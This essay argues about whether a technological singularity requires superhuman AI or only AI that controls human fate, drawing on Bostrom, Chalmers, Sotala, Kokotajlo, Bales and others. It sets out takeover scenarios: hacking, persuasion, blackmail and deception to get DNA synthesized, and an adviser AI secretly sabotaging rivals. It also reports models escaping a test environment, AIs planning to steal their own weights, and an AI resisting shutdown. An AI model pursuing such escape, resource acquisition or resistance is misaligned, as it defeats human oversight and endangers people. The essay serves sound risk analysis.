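# Does a singularity require AI smarter than humans, or only AI that controls human fate?

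## What is a singularity, and where does intelligence enter the definition?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in technological change after which human affairs can no longer continue as before. Most writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring it about, and many define it as the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. A rival view places it at the threshold of influence, the moment when AI, rather than people, determines what happens to humanity, regardless of how intelligent that AI is. The two events might happen together, but one might also happen long before the other, or without it.

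### Intelligence, agency and access

Intelligence here means the ability to work out how to reach goals in many kinds of situation. Someone who moves to a foreign city and soon finds a flat, a job and a doctor is using it, because no single skill is enough for all three. Narrow AI is competent in only one domain or a few, however well it performs there. A satellite navigation system is narrow because it can only find routes, even though it does so faster than any driver.

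In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. No such intellect is known to exist. The closest everyday comparison is a colleague who knows more chemistry than the best chemist and is also the best negotiator and judge of character anyone has known.

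Bostrom's definition requires a system to outperform humans in "practically every field", which helps answer a common objection. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, point out that AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. They conclude that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale, so the question of which is more intelligent has no answer. That seems right for a system with such uneven abilities. But a system ahead in practically every field would rank higher on almost any scale, so the objection doesn't defeat Bostrom's definition, even if it defeats vaguer talk of "smarter than humans".

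Agency is a system's capacity to choose and carry out actions toward a goal without a person directing each step. A driverless taxi has agency in this sense because it makes turns itself, while a navigation system only suggests them to a driver. Riemer and Peter describe today's AI agents as language models that run in a loop to work through a task step by step, with the goal stored outside the model and fed back in at every cycle.

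An effector is anything through which a system changes the world. The taxi's effectors are its steering and brakes. Other systems act through a bank account, a power grid or a robot arm. A person who follows a system's advice is also an effector, like the driver who follows the navigation system's directions. Access means the effectors a system can reach and the permissions it has to use them. By these definitions, greater intelligence doesn't necessarily bring greater access. A junior clerk with the company's payment password has more access to its money than a Nobel laureate in economics without it.

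### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir in which Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his fellow mathematician about accelerating technological progress and changes in the way people live. The trend seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. (In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving in the ordinary way.) Ulam's sentence describes technology bringing familiar human life to an end, but does not mention a superhuman mind. One sentence in a memoir is thin evidence of what von Neumann believed. The memoir also describes his late work on automata and his interest in the nervous system, so he may have had thinking machines in mind even though Ulam did not report them.

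Alan Turing had already linked machine intelligence to control in 1951. He expected that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control, as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas (Muehlhauser, 2012).

The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument goes like this:

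1. Suppose there is an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far outdoes every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. People therefore need never invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

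The philosopher David Chalmers later restated this argument with explicit premises. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) uses "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Good's reasoning supports the third premise and rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that every gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

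That thesis could fail. Chalmers imagines a 10% increase in intelligence that yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5% in the one after. If the gains kept halving, they would compound to a total of about 21%, and there would be no intelligence explosion. Design ability might also have little to do with other kinds of intelligence.

Chalmers notes that the loop could begin with a system well below humans in overall intelligence if that system could improve itself or design better successors, though he adds that humans are the clearest example of anything with that ability. The last step of Good's argument also leaves room for an intelligence explosion that people survive with their authority intact, provided the machine is docile.

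Good's loop also depends on the physical world at some point. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Forethought distinguishes feedback in software, chip technology and chip production, and expects the last to be the slowest because it requires new factories. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that by August 2026 AI was beginning to automate research, but that people still chose the goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

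The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tied the word to superhuman intelligence. In 1983, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he predicted "intelligences greater than our own" and a world that would then pass beyond human understanding. Most later writers rely on his statement in *Technological Singularity* (1993). There he quoted Ulam's sentence, judged that von Neumann had been thinking of normal progress, and argued instead that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, Vinge wrote, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

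Vinge makes a definition and a prediction here. He is free to reserve the word for superhuman intelligence, but the glut of riches is a prediction about what advanced technology would do without superhuman minds, and it could be wrong. Elsewhere in the essay, he describes a future in which hardware becomes very powerful, nothing ever "wakes up", and people enjoy a golden age that is also the end of progress. He gives no argument that people would stay in charge if the machines never woke up.

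Vinge allowed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. His singularity therefore requires something smarter than today's humans, but not necessarily an AI. He also distinguished minds that are merely faster than ours from minds that are deeper.

Good expected an intelligence explosion and hoped the machine would be docile, but Vinge thought that hope was misplaced. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. On this view, superior intelligence leads more or less automatically to loss of human control, which explains why Vinge saw little need to define the two separately.

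### Causes and outcomes

In 2010 Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed nine meanings of "singularity" in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Several of them appear in Vinge's essay alone. Sandberg warned that writers conflate things that would probably, but not necessarily, happen together. The table groups his nine meanings by what has to be true for the word to apply.

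| Meaning in Sandberg's list | What marks the singularity | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Cause |
| Emergence of superintelligence | A smarter-than-human intelligence exists | Cause |
| Prediction horizon | People can no longer foresee the future from what they know | Outcome |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Outcome |
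| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings on a crisis, after which things must work differently | Outcome |
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Pace |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of better technology | Pace |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow | Pace |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some domain becomes infinite in finite time | Pace |

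Only the two cause-based meanings include greater intelligence in the definition. The outcome-based ones leave the trigger open, sometimes explicitly. Sandberg says that either rapid change or superhuman intelligence could produce a prediction horizon. A phase transition might consist of artificial minds succeeding humanity, or of what systems theorists call a metasystem transition, in which separate units come under a higher level of control. Single cells did this when they formed multicellular bodies, and no cell had to be more intelligent than the others. Sandberg describes the controlling mechanism in such transitions as rudimentary at first, mostly coordinating the parts, which often come to depend on the larger whole.

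The meanings that concern pace do not need machine intelligence either, and here there is a small proof. Sandberg reviews a model of population growth by the economist Michael Kremer. Let L be the number of people and A the level of technology. More people have more ideas, and new technology builds on old, so technology grows in proportion to both: A′ = BLA, where B is a constant. Assume too that extra output goes to feeding extra people, so income per head stays at subsistence. Population then obeys L′ = kL², where k is another constant. If L₀ is the starting population, the solution is

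L(t) = L₀ / (1 − kL₀t),

which becomes infinite at t = 1/(kL₀). This is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, and there are no thinking machines in it, only people. Actual population growth left that path in the 1970s. Sandberg's reading, which seems the sensible one, is that an infinity in such a model marks the place where other forces take over and the old pattern of growth ends.

Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that some of these meanings contradict one another when taken strictly. For example, anyone who forecasts the year 2099 by extending a smooth curve of computing progress past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI denies that such minds make the future unpredictable, and also denies that progress would leave the curve once those minds began improving themselves.

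Recent works still define a singularity by superhuman intelligence, by its consequences, or by both. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) defines it by its result, a burst of breakthroughs that changes the human condition within a single lifetime. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes both cause and outcome in its definition: superintelligence appears, and from then on the development of AI is out of human control. *Tech company singularities* uses no comparison with a human mind and instead defines the threshold by whether a technology company could become a world leader in essentially any industry about a year after its board and chief executive chose to.

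### Which part of the dispute is about words

On July 25, 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Riemer and Peter answered with a cause-based test, under which a singularity requires machines that exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves. They wrote that OpenAI's systems did neither. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, looked instead for a loss of control together with an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He found none of these, since the models were pursuing a task that people had assigned and OpenAI could still shut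 them down.

Altman used a looser standard. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) had already declared the world "past the event horizon" while observing that people still died of disease and that robots did not yet walk the streets. By December 2026 he was saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", which seems a weaker claim. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, notes that the term has no agreed measurable threshold. All of these people could agree on every fact about the Hugging Face break-in and still disagree about whether to use the word. That part of the dispute is about what the word means, so more evidence about AI will not settle it.

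In his December remarks, Altman also said he wanted governments to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, because "Things that we can't understand may also be harder for us to control". His empirical hypothesis is that a gap in intelligence reduces people's understanding of AI, which weakens their control over it. This may well be true, but people could still lose control of an AI no smarter than they are, because they can understand a system and still lack the means to stop it.

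Chalmers writes that people care about the singularity because they care about particular capacities that might explode, such as the capacity to do science, create weapons or take over the world. Whether each of these grows along with intelligence has to be answered case by case. The argument for an explosion requires only some ability that amplifies itself, which might be programming skill, and a link from that ability to the one people care about. It can therefore work without a single quantity called intelligence.

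Under Vinge's definition, a singularity requires AI smarter than humans, if we set aside the other routes he allows to superhuman intelligence, namely enhanced humans and computer networks. Because this is true by definition, it doesn't help us predict what will happen. The substantive question is whether AI could come to determine what happens to humanity while no AI is more intelligent than people.

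An AI that controls human fate must determine what happens to humanity, not just cause harm. A software fault that blacked out a continent would be a catastrophe, but people would still decide how to rebuild. People losing control is not enough either, because in a complexity disaster nobody may be in control. The question is whether controlling human fate requires superior intelligence, not whether superior intelligence would be sufficient, which Good's remark about docility already puts in doubt. One workable route without superior intelligence would show that it is not strictly necessary, even if that route were much less likely than the one Vinge feared.

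## What would it mean for AI to control human fate?

On the rival view, a singularity happens when AI gains enough influence to control human fate, but it isn't obvious how anyone would recognise when this had happened. If a government followed an AI system's advice on every budget for ten years, the system might be running the country, or it might only be good at proposing what ministers would have chosen anyway. Researchers have proposed several measures of how much power an AI holds or how much people have lost, but these often give different results for the same case.

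### Ruling the world or wrecking it

The most demanding measure is the decisive strategic advantage, a term Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The definition, quoted in Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, requires technological and other advantages great enough for an AI "to achieve complete world domination". Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* connects this advantage to Bostrom's earlier idea of a "singleton", a permanent world government with only one decision-making agency. Whoever has the advantage could create a singleton and use it to dictate the future.

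A group of people could hold a decisive strategic advantage. Pimpale's example is an international AI project, backed by a treaty with strong punishments for countries that defect, that would give the project's leaders this advantage. So a decisive strategic advantage can exist without AI controlling human fate.

An actor can also have such an advantage and not use it. For some years after 1945, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Pimpale recounts that some senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. Nobody knows whether the monopoly was decisive, because nobody tested it. In KatjaGrace's online reading group on Bostrom's book (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one participant argued that the US could have dominated the world with its first few bombs. Another replied that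 the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

Bostrom separates the ability to dominate from the willingness to do it. Pimpale requires both the ability and the "plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while the actor's own technology continues to advance. Under Pimpale's definition, a germ that kills 99% of people might give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy, which would never release it. This definition makes sense for judging threats, but Bostrom's seems better for the question of who controls human fate, because being able to decide an outcome is different from actually deciding it.

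The definition of a decisive strategic advantage also excludes AI that could cause mass destruction but could not rule. For example, an AI might launch an attack that kills most of humanity and destroys the AI too, leaving it unable to dominate anyone. Sotala proposed a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which an AI has when its advantages are great enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala counts a risk as catastrophic if it could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill at least ten million people.

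Part of Sotala's argument in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* is that if two AIs could each take over the world given enough preparation, each has a reason to act before the other does, even with a poor chance of success. The result might be hundreds of millions of deaths and no takeover. Sotala adds that the capabilities needed to cause such a catastrophe could appear anywhere between near-term narrow AI and full superintelligence.

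However, a major strategic advantage is a measure of how much harm an AI could do, not of who decides what happens. Each world war killed more than ten million people, yet people still determined what came next. Even permanent harm doesn't necessarily give anyone control over human fate. Bales (2025) cites two of the philosopher Toby Ord's examples of existential catastrophe: a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a permanent dystopian dictatorship. Unlike the dictatorship, the collapse may leave no one in charge.

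### Changes that people cannot stop

The computer scientists Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, proposed a threshold that doesn't depend on who rules. They call an AI system or technology prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that meets two conditions:

1. The transformation would be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
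2. No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every one of them suddenly agreed to try.

Changing the character of the transformation doesn't count as stopping it. An "AI system" here means any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. A market of trading programs could therefore be prepotent even if no single program was.

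Critch and Krueger deliberately avoid starting from superintelligence. They accept that it would plausibly be enough to threaten human survival, but argue that a system could do so without every competence in Bostrom's definition. They also don't want to assume that AI behaves roughly like a rational agent, as they think Bostrom's case for superintelligence being unstoppable does. Instead they name narrower abilities that might be sufficient: outperforming the world's top scientists and engineers combined, copying itself too fast for civilisation to respond, or manipulating nations into giving up their resources. An AI with the first ability would be close to superintelligent anyway, so the case for a separate threshold rests mostly on replication and manipulation.

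They also define "unsurvivable" AI, whose deployment would create conditions in which the human species can't live. All unsurvivable AI is prepotent, and all prepotent AI is transformative, meaning that it meets at least the first condition. If T stands for the date when each kind is first in use, then

T(transformative) ≤ T(prepotent) ≤ T(unsurvivable).

The dates can differ because a system already in use can become prepotent later. Between the second date and the third, people can't stop the transformation but, Critch and Krueger write, may still be able to direct it, so prepotence alone doesn't mean that AI controls human fate. They expect that interval to be dangerous because humans need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and an arbitrary prepotent AI would be about as likely to preserve these as an arbitrary planet would be to have them. But developers don't pick AI systems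 at random, and Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the odds depend on how much effort people put into safety.

People might also lose their influence while they still have the physical means to stop AI. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that the important date is the point of no return, when people who are trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. This could come years before any AI has political control. Kokotajlo gives three examples:

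- A superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to give it acceptable goals. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger.
- Weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy. AI capabilities are improving much faster than safety methods, and there is too much money at stake for politicians to slow things down.
- AI is good at persuasion and not much else. Persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously.

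Only the first example includes an AI more capable than people. The other two don't show a weak AI controlling human fate, because the weak systems only remove the obstacles to something worse, and people still make the decisions, even if they make them badly.

Kokotajlo's test is also easier to meet than Critch and Krueger's second condition. If everyone agreed, humanity could presumably switch off the weak AIs in the economy, so those AIs aren't prepotent. But not everyone will agree. A loss can be permanent because nobody has the means to undo it, or because nobody can organise the people who do. It is harder to be sure that a political deadlock is permanent, since one frightening accident might end it.

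### Losing control and gaining it

None of these measures defines control itself. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, found the same gap in much of the writing on loss of control. They define control as the ability to set goals that are realistic but "not a foregone conclusion", and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway. Nor can anyone be in control of winning a fair lottery. According to Chin and colleagues, an actor needs four things to be in control:

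1. It can set goals, and replace them when they fail or stop being useful.
2. It has a working control loop, in which it senses its surroundings, decides what to do, acts, and then senses again.
3. It has enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs its plans, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety.
4. Its parts have goals that fit well enough with its own.

A heating system illustrates the second and third requirements. It fails if its thermostat breaks, or if the thermostat works but the heater is too weak for a blizzard. The fourth requirement is not met when a delivery company's driver steals the truck, and the company loses control of the delivery to the driver.

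However, people often lose control without anyone else gaining it. Chin and colleagues describe courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Such a court may no longer reach sound verdicts reliably, even though no AI is running it. Chin and colleagues conclude that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that AI far below superintelligence is enough to cause this.

Chin and colleagues define loss of control broadly enough to include a tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport. They answer the concern that this makes the concept trivial by arguing that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. On the *Titanic*, the captain lost the ship and his life, while some passengers lost their luggage but still reached America. Chin and colleagues express this idea with a function f(g, s), which equals "yes" when system s is a reliable way for an actor to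 achieve goal g. The actor is in control of g if at least one such system is available to them. For example, people might have a reliable way to feed everyone but no reliable way to change who sets economic policy.

A claim that humanity has lost control has to specify a goal. For human fate, the relevant goals are the highest-level ones, such as surviving as a species and choosing what kind of society to live in. The claim should also specify whether the loss is permanent. A driver who skids on a wet road has lost control, but may regain it a second later or may never regain it.

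The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales looks at what people would lose if AI seized power. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three forms of disempowerment:

- Domination means that AI has illegitimate power over people and can get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach has power over the players too, but with their consent and for their benefit.
- Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form relationships.
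- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Bales points out that treating every gain in power by AI as a loss for humans confuses power over people with power to do things. Power over people requires someone who is subject to it, but a person can gain power to do things without anyone else losing anything. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients become healthier. People usually expect AI to seek power because money and technology help with almost any goal, and this reason concerns power to do things.

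The argument therefore needs another step to reach human disempowerment. AI might take resources that people need, or it might want power over people to use their labour or keep them from interfering. Bales thinks both would be far more threatening if the AI's goals were so large that no amount of resources could satisfy them.

Controlling people may also be worthwhile only for AI of middling capability. A weak system can't do it, while a very strong one may have little use for human labour and little to fear from human resistance. More intelligent AI may therefore not always be more interested in ruling people, although a very strong AI could still incapacitate them by taking the resources they need to survive. Bales considers the assumptions behind the most radical forms of disempowerment speculative and is sceptical of AI takeover overall.

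Disenfranchisement comes closest to the threshold of influence, but the two aren't the same. Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Humans would have no say in most of civilisation, but they would still decide their own future, at least for as long as the AIs left the Earth alone.

### Four cases

These distinctions allow a more exact definition of the threshold of influence. AI crosses it when the actions of AI systems, rather than people's choices, in fact determine which broad future humanity gets, and people have no practical way to take that decision back. An AI could meet both conditions without being intelligent, and it could meet them by destroying humanity rather than governing it.

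Four imaginary cases make it possible to compare the measures:

- In the runaway virus case, simple machines copy themselves and consume the Earth's resources faster than people can destroy them. The machines have no plans, and people have already lost the race.
- In the nuclear trigger case, a simple program will launch a large arsenal if its sensors report an attack. It hasn't fired, and its owners could still disconnect it.
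- In the AI advisers case, companies and ministries follow the advice of many AI systems, each about as intelligent as a good human manager, because anyone who ignores the advice falls behind. People live comfortably. They could go back to deciding for themselves if they all agreed to, but nobody can bring that agreement about.
- In the idle superintelligence case, an AI could overcome any opposition and nobody can remove it, but so far it has left every decision to people.

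| Measure | Runaway virus | Nuclear trigger | AI advisers | Idle superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | No, it can't rule | No, it can't rule | Only if the advisers act together | Yes |
| Major strategic advantage | Yes | Yes | Yes, if bad advice could kill ten million people | Yes |
| Prepotent AI | Yes | No, while people can disconnect it | No, while people could stop it by agreeing | Yes, if it is going to act |
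| Point of no return | Passed | Not passed, if its owners are open to persuasion | Passed | Passed, unless people can still influence what it will do |
| Humans have lost control | Yes | Partly: they can't reliably avoid a nuclear war | Partly: they reach everyday goals but can't change course | Arguable: they reach their goals only while it stays idle |
| AI has gained control | No | No | Only if the advisers set goals of their own | Not yet |
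| Form of disempowerment | Incapacitation and disenfranchisement | None until it fires | Disenfranchisement | Potential domination |
| Threshold of influence | Passed, by destruction | Not passed | Passed | Not passed, but people can no longer prevent it |

The major strategic advantage doesn't distinguish these cases, since all four could kill enough people. Only the idle superintelligence clearly has a decisive strategic advantage, and it hasn't decided anything. The advisers decide a great deal, but they may compete with one another, in which case none of them could dominate the world. A single adviser might be able to. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by ignoring it. In one of Sotala's scenarios, an adviser like this makes its company too powerful for society to stop and secretly sabotages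 rival AI projects. Sotala classes that as a decisive advantage, and the gradual handover of decisions to many AIs as a major one.

Prepotence and the point of no return give opposite results for the advisers. Critch and Krueger ask what humanity could do if it suddenly agreed, and in that case it could dismiss its advisers tomorrow. Kokotajlo asks what real people can get other people to do. His test seems right for deciding who controls human fate, because people have little power if they can use it only when billions of them change their minds at once. But if the advisers made a disastrous mistake and people did agree to dismiss them, we would learn that AI had never crossed the threshold.

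Suppose the advisers changed people's preferences until everyone was happy with their advice. People might then seem fully in control by Chin and colleagues' definition, because the goals they had set would be met. Bales doesn't count shaping preferences as disenfranchisement in the strict sense either, but thinks it raises similar issues. Whether people would still control their fate depends partly on where their goals came from, which none of the measures in the table fully addresses.

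The idle superintelligence shows why the ability to decide human fate matters even when it isn't used. Bales notes that on some philosophers' accounts, domination requires only the ability to control people, as when an absolute monarch happens to leave his subjects alone. The idle superintelligence hasn't yet settled what happens to people, so it hasn't crossed the threshold of influence. But by the time it did, people would have lost the ability to prevent it some time earlier. Anyone who wants to keep AI from controlling human fate therefore has to act before AI is able to.

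In the virus case, AI decides human fate, and afterward nobody controls anything. So if a very simple system could destroy humanity, AI could decide human fate without superior intelligence, which would support part of the rival view. It wouldn't follow that such a system could rule people or stay in power.

### Can a gradual loss have a threshold?

All this assumes a threshold, but people might instead lose influence gradually, with no particular day on which it is gone. Kokotajlo concedes that the loss could take several years and might even have begun years ago. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" risk, in which advanced AI causes an abrupt catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller, connected disruptions add up. But Kasirzadeh describes these disruptions as gradually crossing critical thresholds, so a slow process can still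 have them.

A point of no return also depends on who is trying to change the outcome and what resources they have. A campaigner with a small budget might lose all influence over AI long before a major government does. Kokotajlo's definition is about the people working to reduce AI risk, so the date could be different for anyone else.

These objections show that the threshold is an approximation, but it could still be a good one if influence falls quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people could change the chance of a good outcome by at most 40 percentage points this year, and by at most 20, 10 and 5 in the next three years. Someone who considers influence lost below 15 points would put the point of no return in the third year, and someone who sets the line at 8 would put it only a year later. If influence fell by one point a year instead, their dates would be seven years apart.

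Whether a threshold is useful therefore depends on how steeply human influence falls, which is an empirical question. Influence might not fall steadily, since better safety methods or a new treaty could restore some of it. Kokotajlo was writing for people planning careers, and a date accurate to within a year is good enough for someone considering a long course of study before starting work on AI risk. If influence declines slowly, a single date would mislead, and it would be better to track influence itself, for example by checking each year which decisions people could still reverse.

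## Why would control require superior intelligence?

Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends mostly on what people do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom attributes this to a modest human lead in general intelligence. That lead gave people language, technology and complex societies, and it grew because each generation could build on the achievements of earlier ones. Bostrom argues that if machines surpass people in general intelligence, human fate will depend on the machines in the same way.

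Human dominance over other species doesn't establish that the most intelligent end up in control, because only one species has ever dominated the planet and a single case can't show which of its advantages was decisive. Anyone who makes this argument must also explain how a machine would turn intelligence into control over people.

### Cognitive superpowers

Bostrom lists six abilities that would help an AI take over and calls them superpowers. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a later session of KatjaGrace's reading group, a system has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so an AI slightly more persuasive than the best lobbyist wouldn't qualify.

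| Superpower | Skills | What it could bring the system |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI, improving cognition | Greater intelligence, and through it the other five |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Distant goals, victory over intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modelling and persuading people | Human helpers, release from confinement, changes in state policy |
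| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Computing power, money, infrastructure, military robots |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Weapons, surveillance, space colonisation |
| Economic productivity | Paid intellectual work | Money for influence, services and hardware |

The last four are mainly ways to get effectors. An AI could also use some of these abilities to acquire others. For example, an AI that was brilliant at strategy but poor at programming could arrange for AI researchers to focus mainly on improving it. Bostrom thinks any of several subsets of the abilities would be enough to acquire the rest.

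Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend a similar view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents their central claim, that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, as an "easy call". The chapter on a conflict between AI and humanity is titled "We'd Lose", and *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the book's website, calls trying to contain or keep up with a superintelligence "a dicey affair". Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, discusses *Control Inversion*, which also argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it to the people racing to build them.

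Someone can believe that a superintelligent AI would defeat humans without knowing how it would win. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can predict the result but not the moves. Bostrom treats any takeover plan a human can write down as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. However, chess players start with equal pieces. The same beginner would probably win if the grandmaster had only a king, so the comparison works only if the AI's intelligence can make up for whatever it lacks at the start.

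The claim also depends on what intelligence means. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the same website, favours describing intelligence by what it does, which is to predict the world and steer it toward chosen outcomes. But if all successful steering counts as intelligence, anything that controls human fate is highly intelligent by definition. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, objects that such a definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. The claim that control requires intelligence is informative only if working out a plan is different from having the means to carry it out.

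### Can intelligence obtain the access it lacks?

One argument for putting intelligence first is that access follows from it:

1. A sufficiently intelligent system can work out which effectors it needs and doesn't have.
2. It can get them by persuading their owners, breaking into their computers, earning money or designing new technology.
3. A lack of access is therefore temporary, but a system that lacks intelligence has no such way to make up for it.

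Bostrom illustrates this with a scenario from Yudkowsky. An AI learns to design DNA that codes for proteins with chosen functions, and emails its designs to laboratories that make DNA to order. It then gets someone to mix the vials that arrive, through payment, blackmail or deception. The proteins form a primitive machine, which builds better machines until the AI can manufacture almost anything at the molecular scale. Bostrom points out that only the scientific steps need superhuman ability, since finding a gullible person doesn't require it and a human thought of the plan. He concludes that a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands", because one accomplice would probably be enough until the AI could build its own physical manipulators.

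But this AI starts with an internet connection, something to offer or threaten, and laboratories that sell to strangers. If the laboratories checked every order carefully, it would need another way to gain control. A superintelligence could not gain control from a computer with no network if nobody ever read its output. It would also be useless there, so anyone who builds an AI to use it will give it at least a little access. To turn that access into control, the AI would need security flaws or persuadable people to exploit, and enough time before anyone notices.

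These conditions seem easy for a superintelligence to meet, but the argument only shows that intelligence is one way to get access. Owners might give an AI of modest ability all the access that a more intelligent one would have to steal.

### Would people stop a less intelligent system?

Those who claim that control requires superior intelligence have to explain why a less intelligent AI with plenty of access would fail. Their best explanation is that people would resist it. Bostrom writes that an agent's ability to shape humanity's future depends on how its capabilities compare with those of agents whose goals conflict with its own. People who notice a threat will study it for weak points and try to switch it off. If they are better at this than the AI is at protecting itself, they will stop it.

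A discussion in *Superintelligence 8* gives good reason to doubt that excellence in a single field would be enough for an AI to take control. One participant worried about an AI that traded shares so well that it collected trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets first, and that anyone who wanted shares would have to turn up in person and sign on paper. The AI might be unbeatable at trading, but people could still stop it from trading.

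However, Bostrom is comparing overall capabilities, which include an agent's capital as well as its intelligence. A dull general with a thousand tanks can defeat a brilliant one who has none. People's ability to resist an AI therefore depends on each side's resources as well as its intelligence.

The argument from resistance also assumes that people are willing to resist. *Can we just pull the plug?*, also on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, says that today's most powerful AIs run in corporate data centres, and that it is hard to get companies to turn off their sources of revenue. It also says that when companies saw AIs planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), they found reasons to dismiss each incident. This is meant as a warning about superintelligence, but it also weakens the argument from resistance, because a company has the same financial reason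 to keep a mediocre AI running if it is profitable.

### Ashby's law

The law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), makes the argument from resistance more precise. Ashby considered a regulator, which is anything that tries to keep a result steady while disturbances push it around. Suppose there are D possible disturbances and the regulator has R possible responses. Suppose also that under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. The number of outcomes that the regulator can't eliminate is then at least D/R. If variety, V, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, this becomes a subtraction in bits:

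V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

If a regulator has 4 responses to 16 disturbances, there will be at least four possible outcomes, or 4 − 2 = 2 bits. The regulator must use at least one response for four or more disturbances, and by assumption, disturbances that get the same response lead to different outcomes.

The same is true of a dial with 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. A disturbance moves the dial forward from zero by 0 to 15 steps, and the regulator can turn it back by 0, 1, 2 or 3. At best, the regulator can make sure the dial always ends at 0, 4, 8 or 12. To return it to zero every time, the regulator would need 16 responses, from 0 to 15 steps back.

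Suppose the regulator is an AI trying to keep running, and the disturbances are 16 things people could do to stop it, such as cancelling its passwords or cutting its power. If only one outcome counts as success for the AI, each response can achieve it against at most one disturbance, so four responses would defeat at most 4 of the 16 attempts. This supports the argument from resistance, especially since people can keep inventing new ways to stop it.

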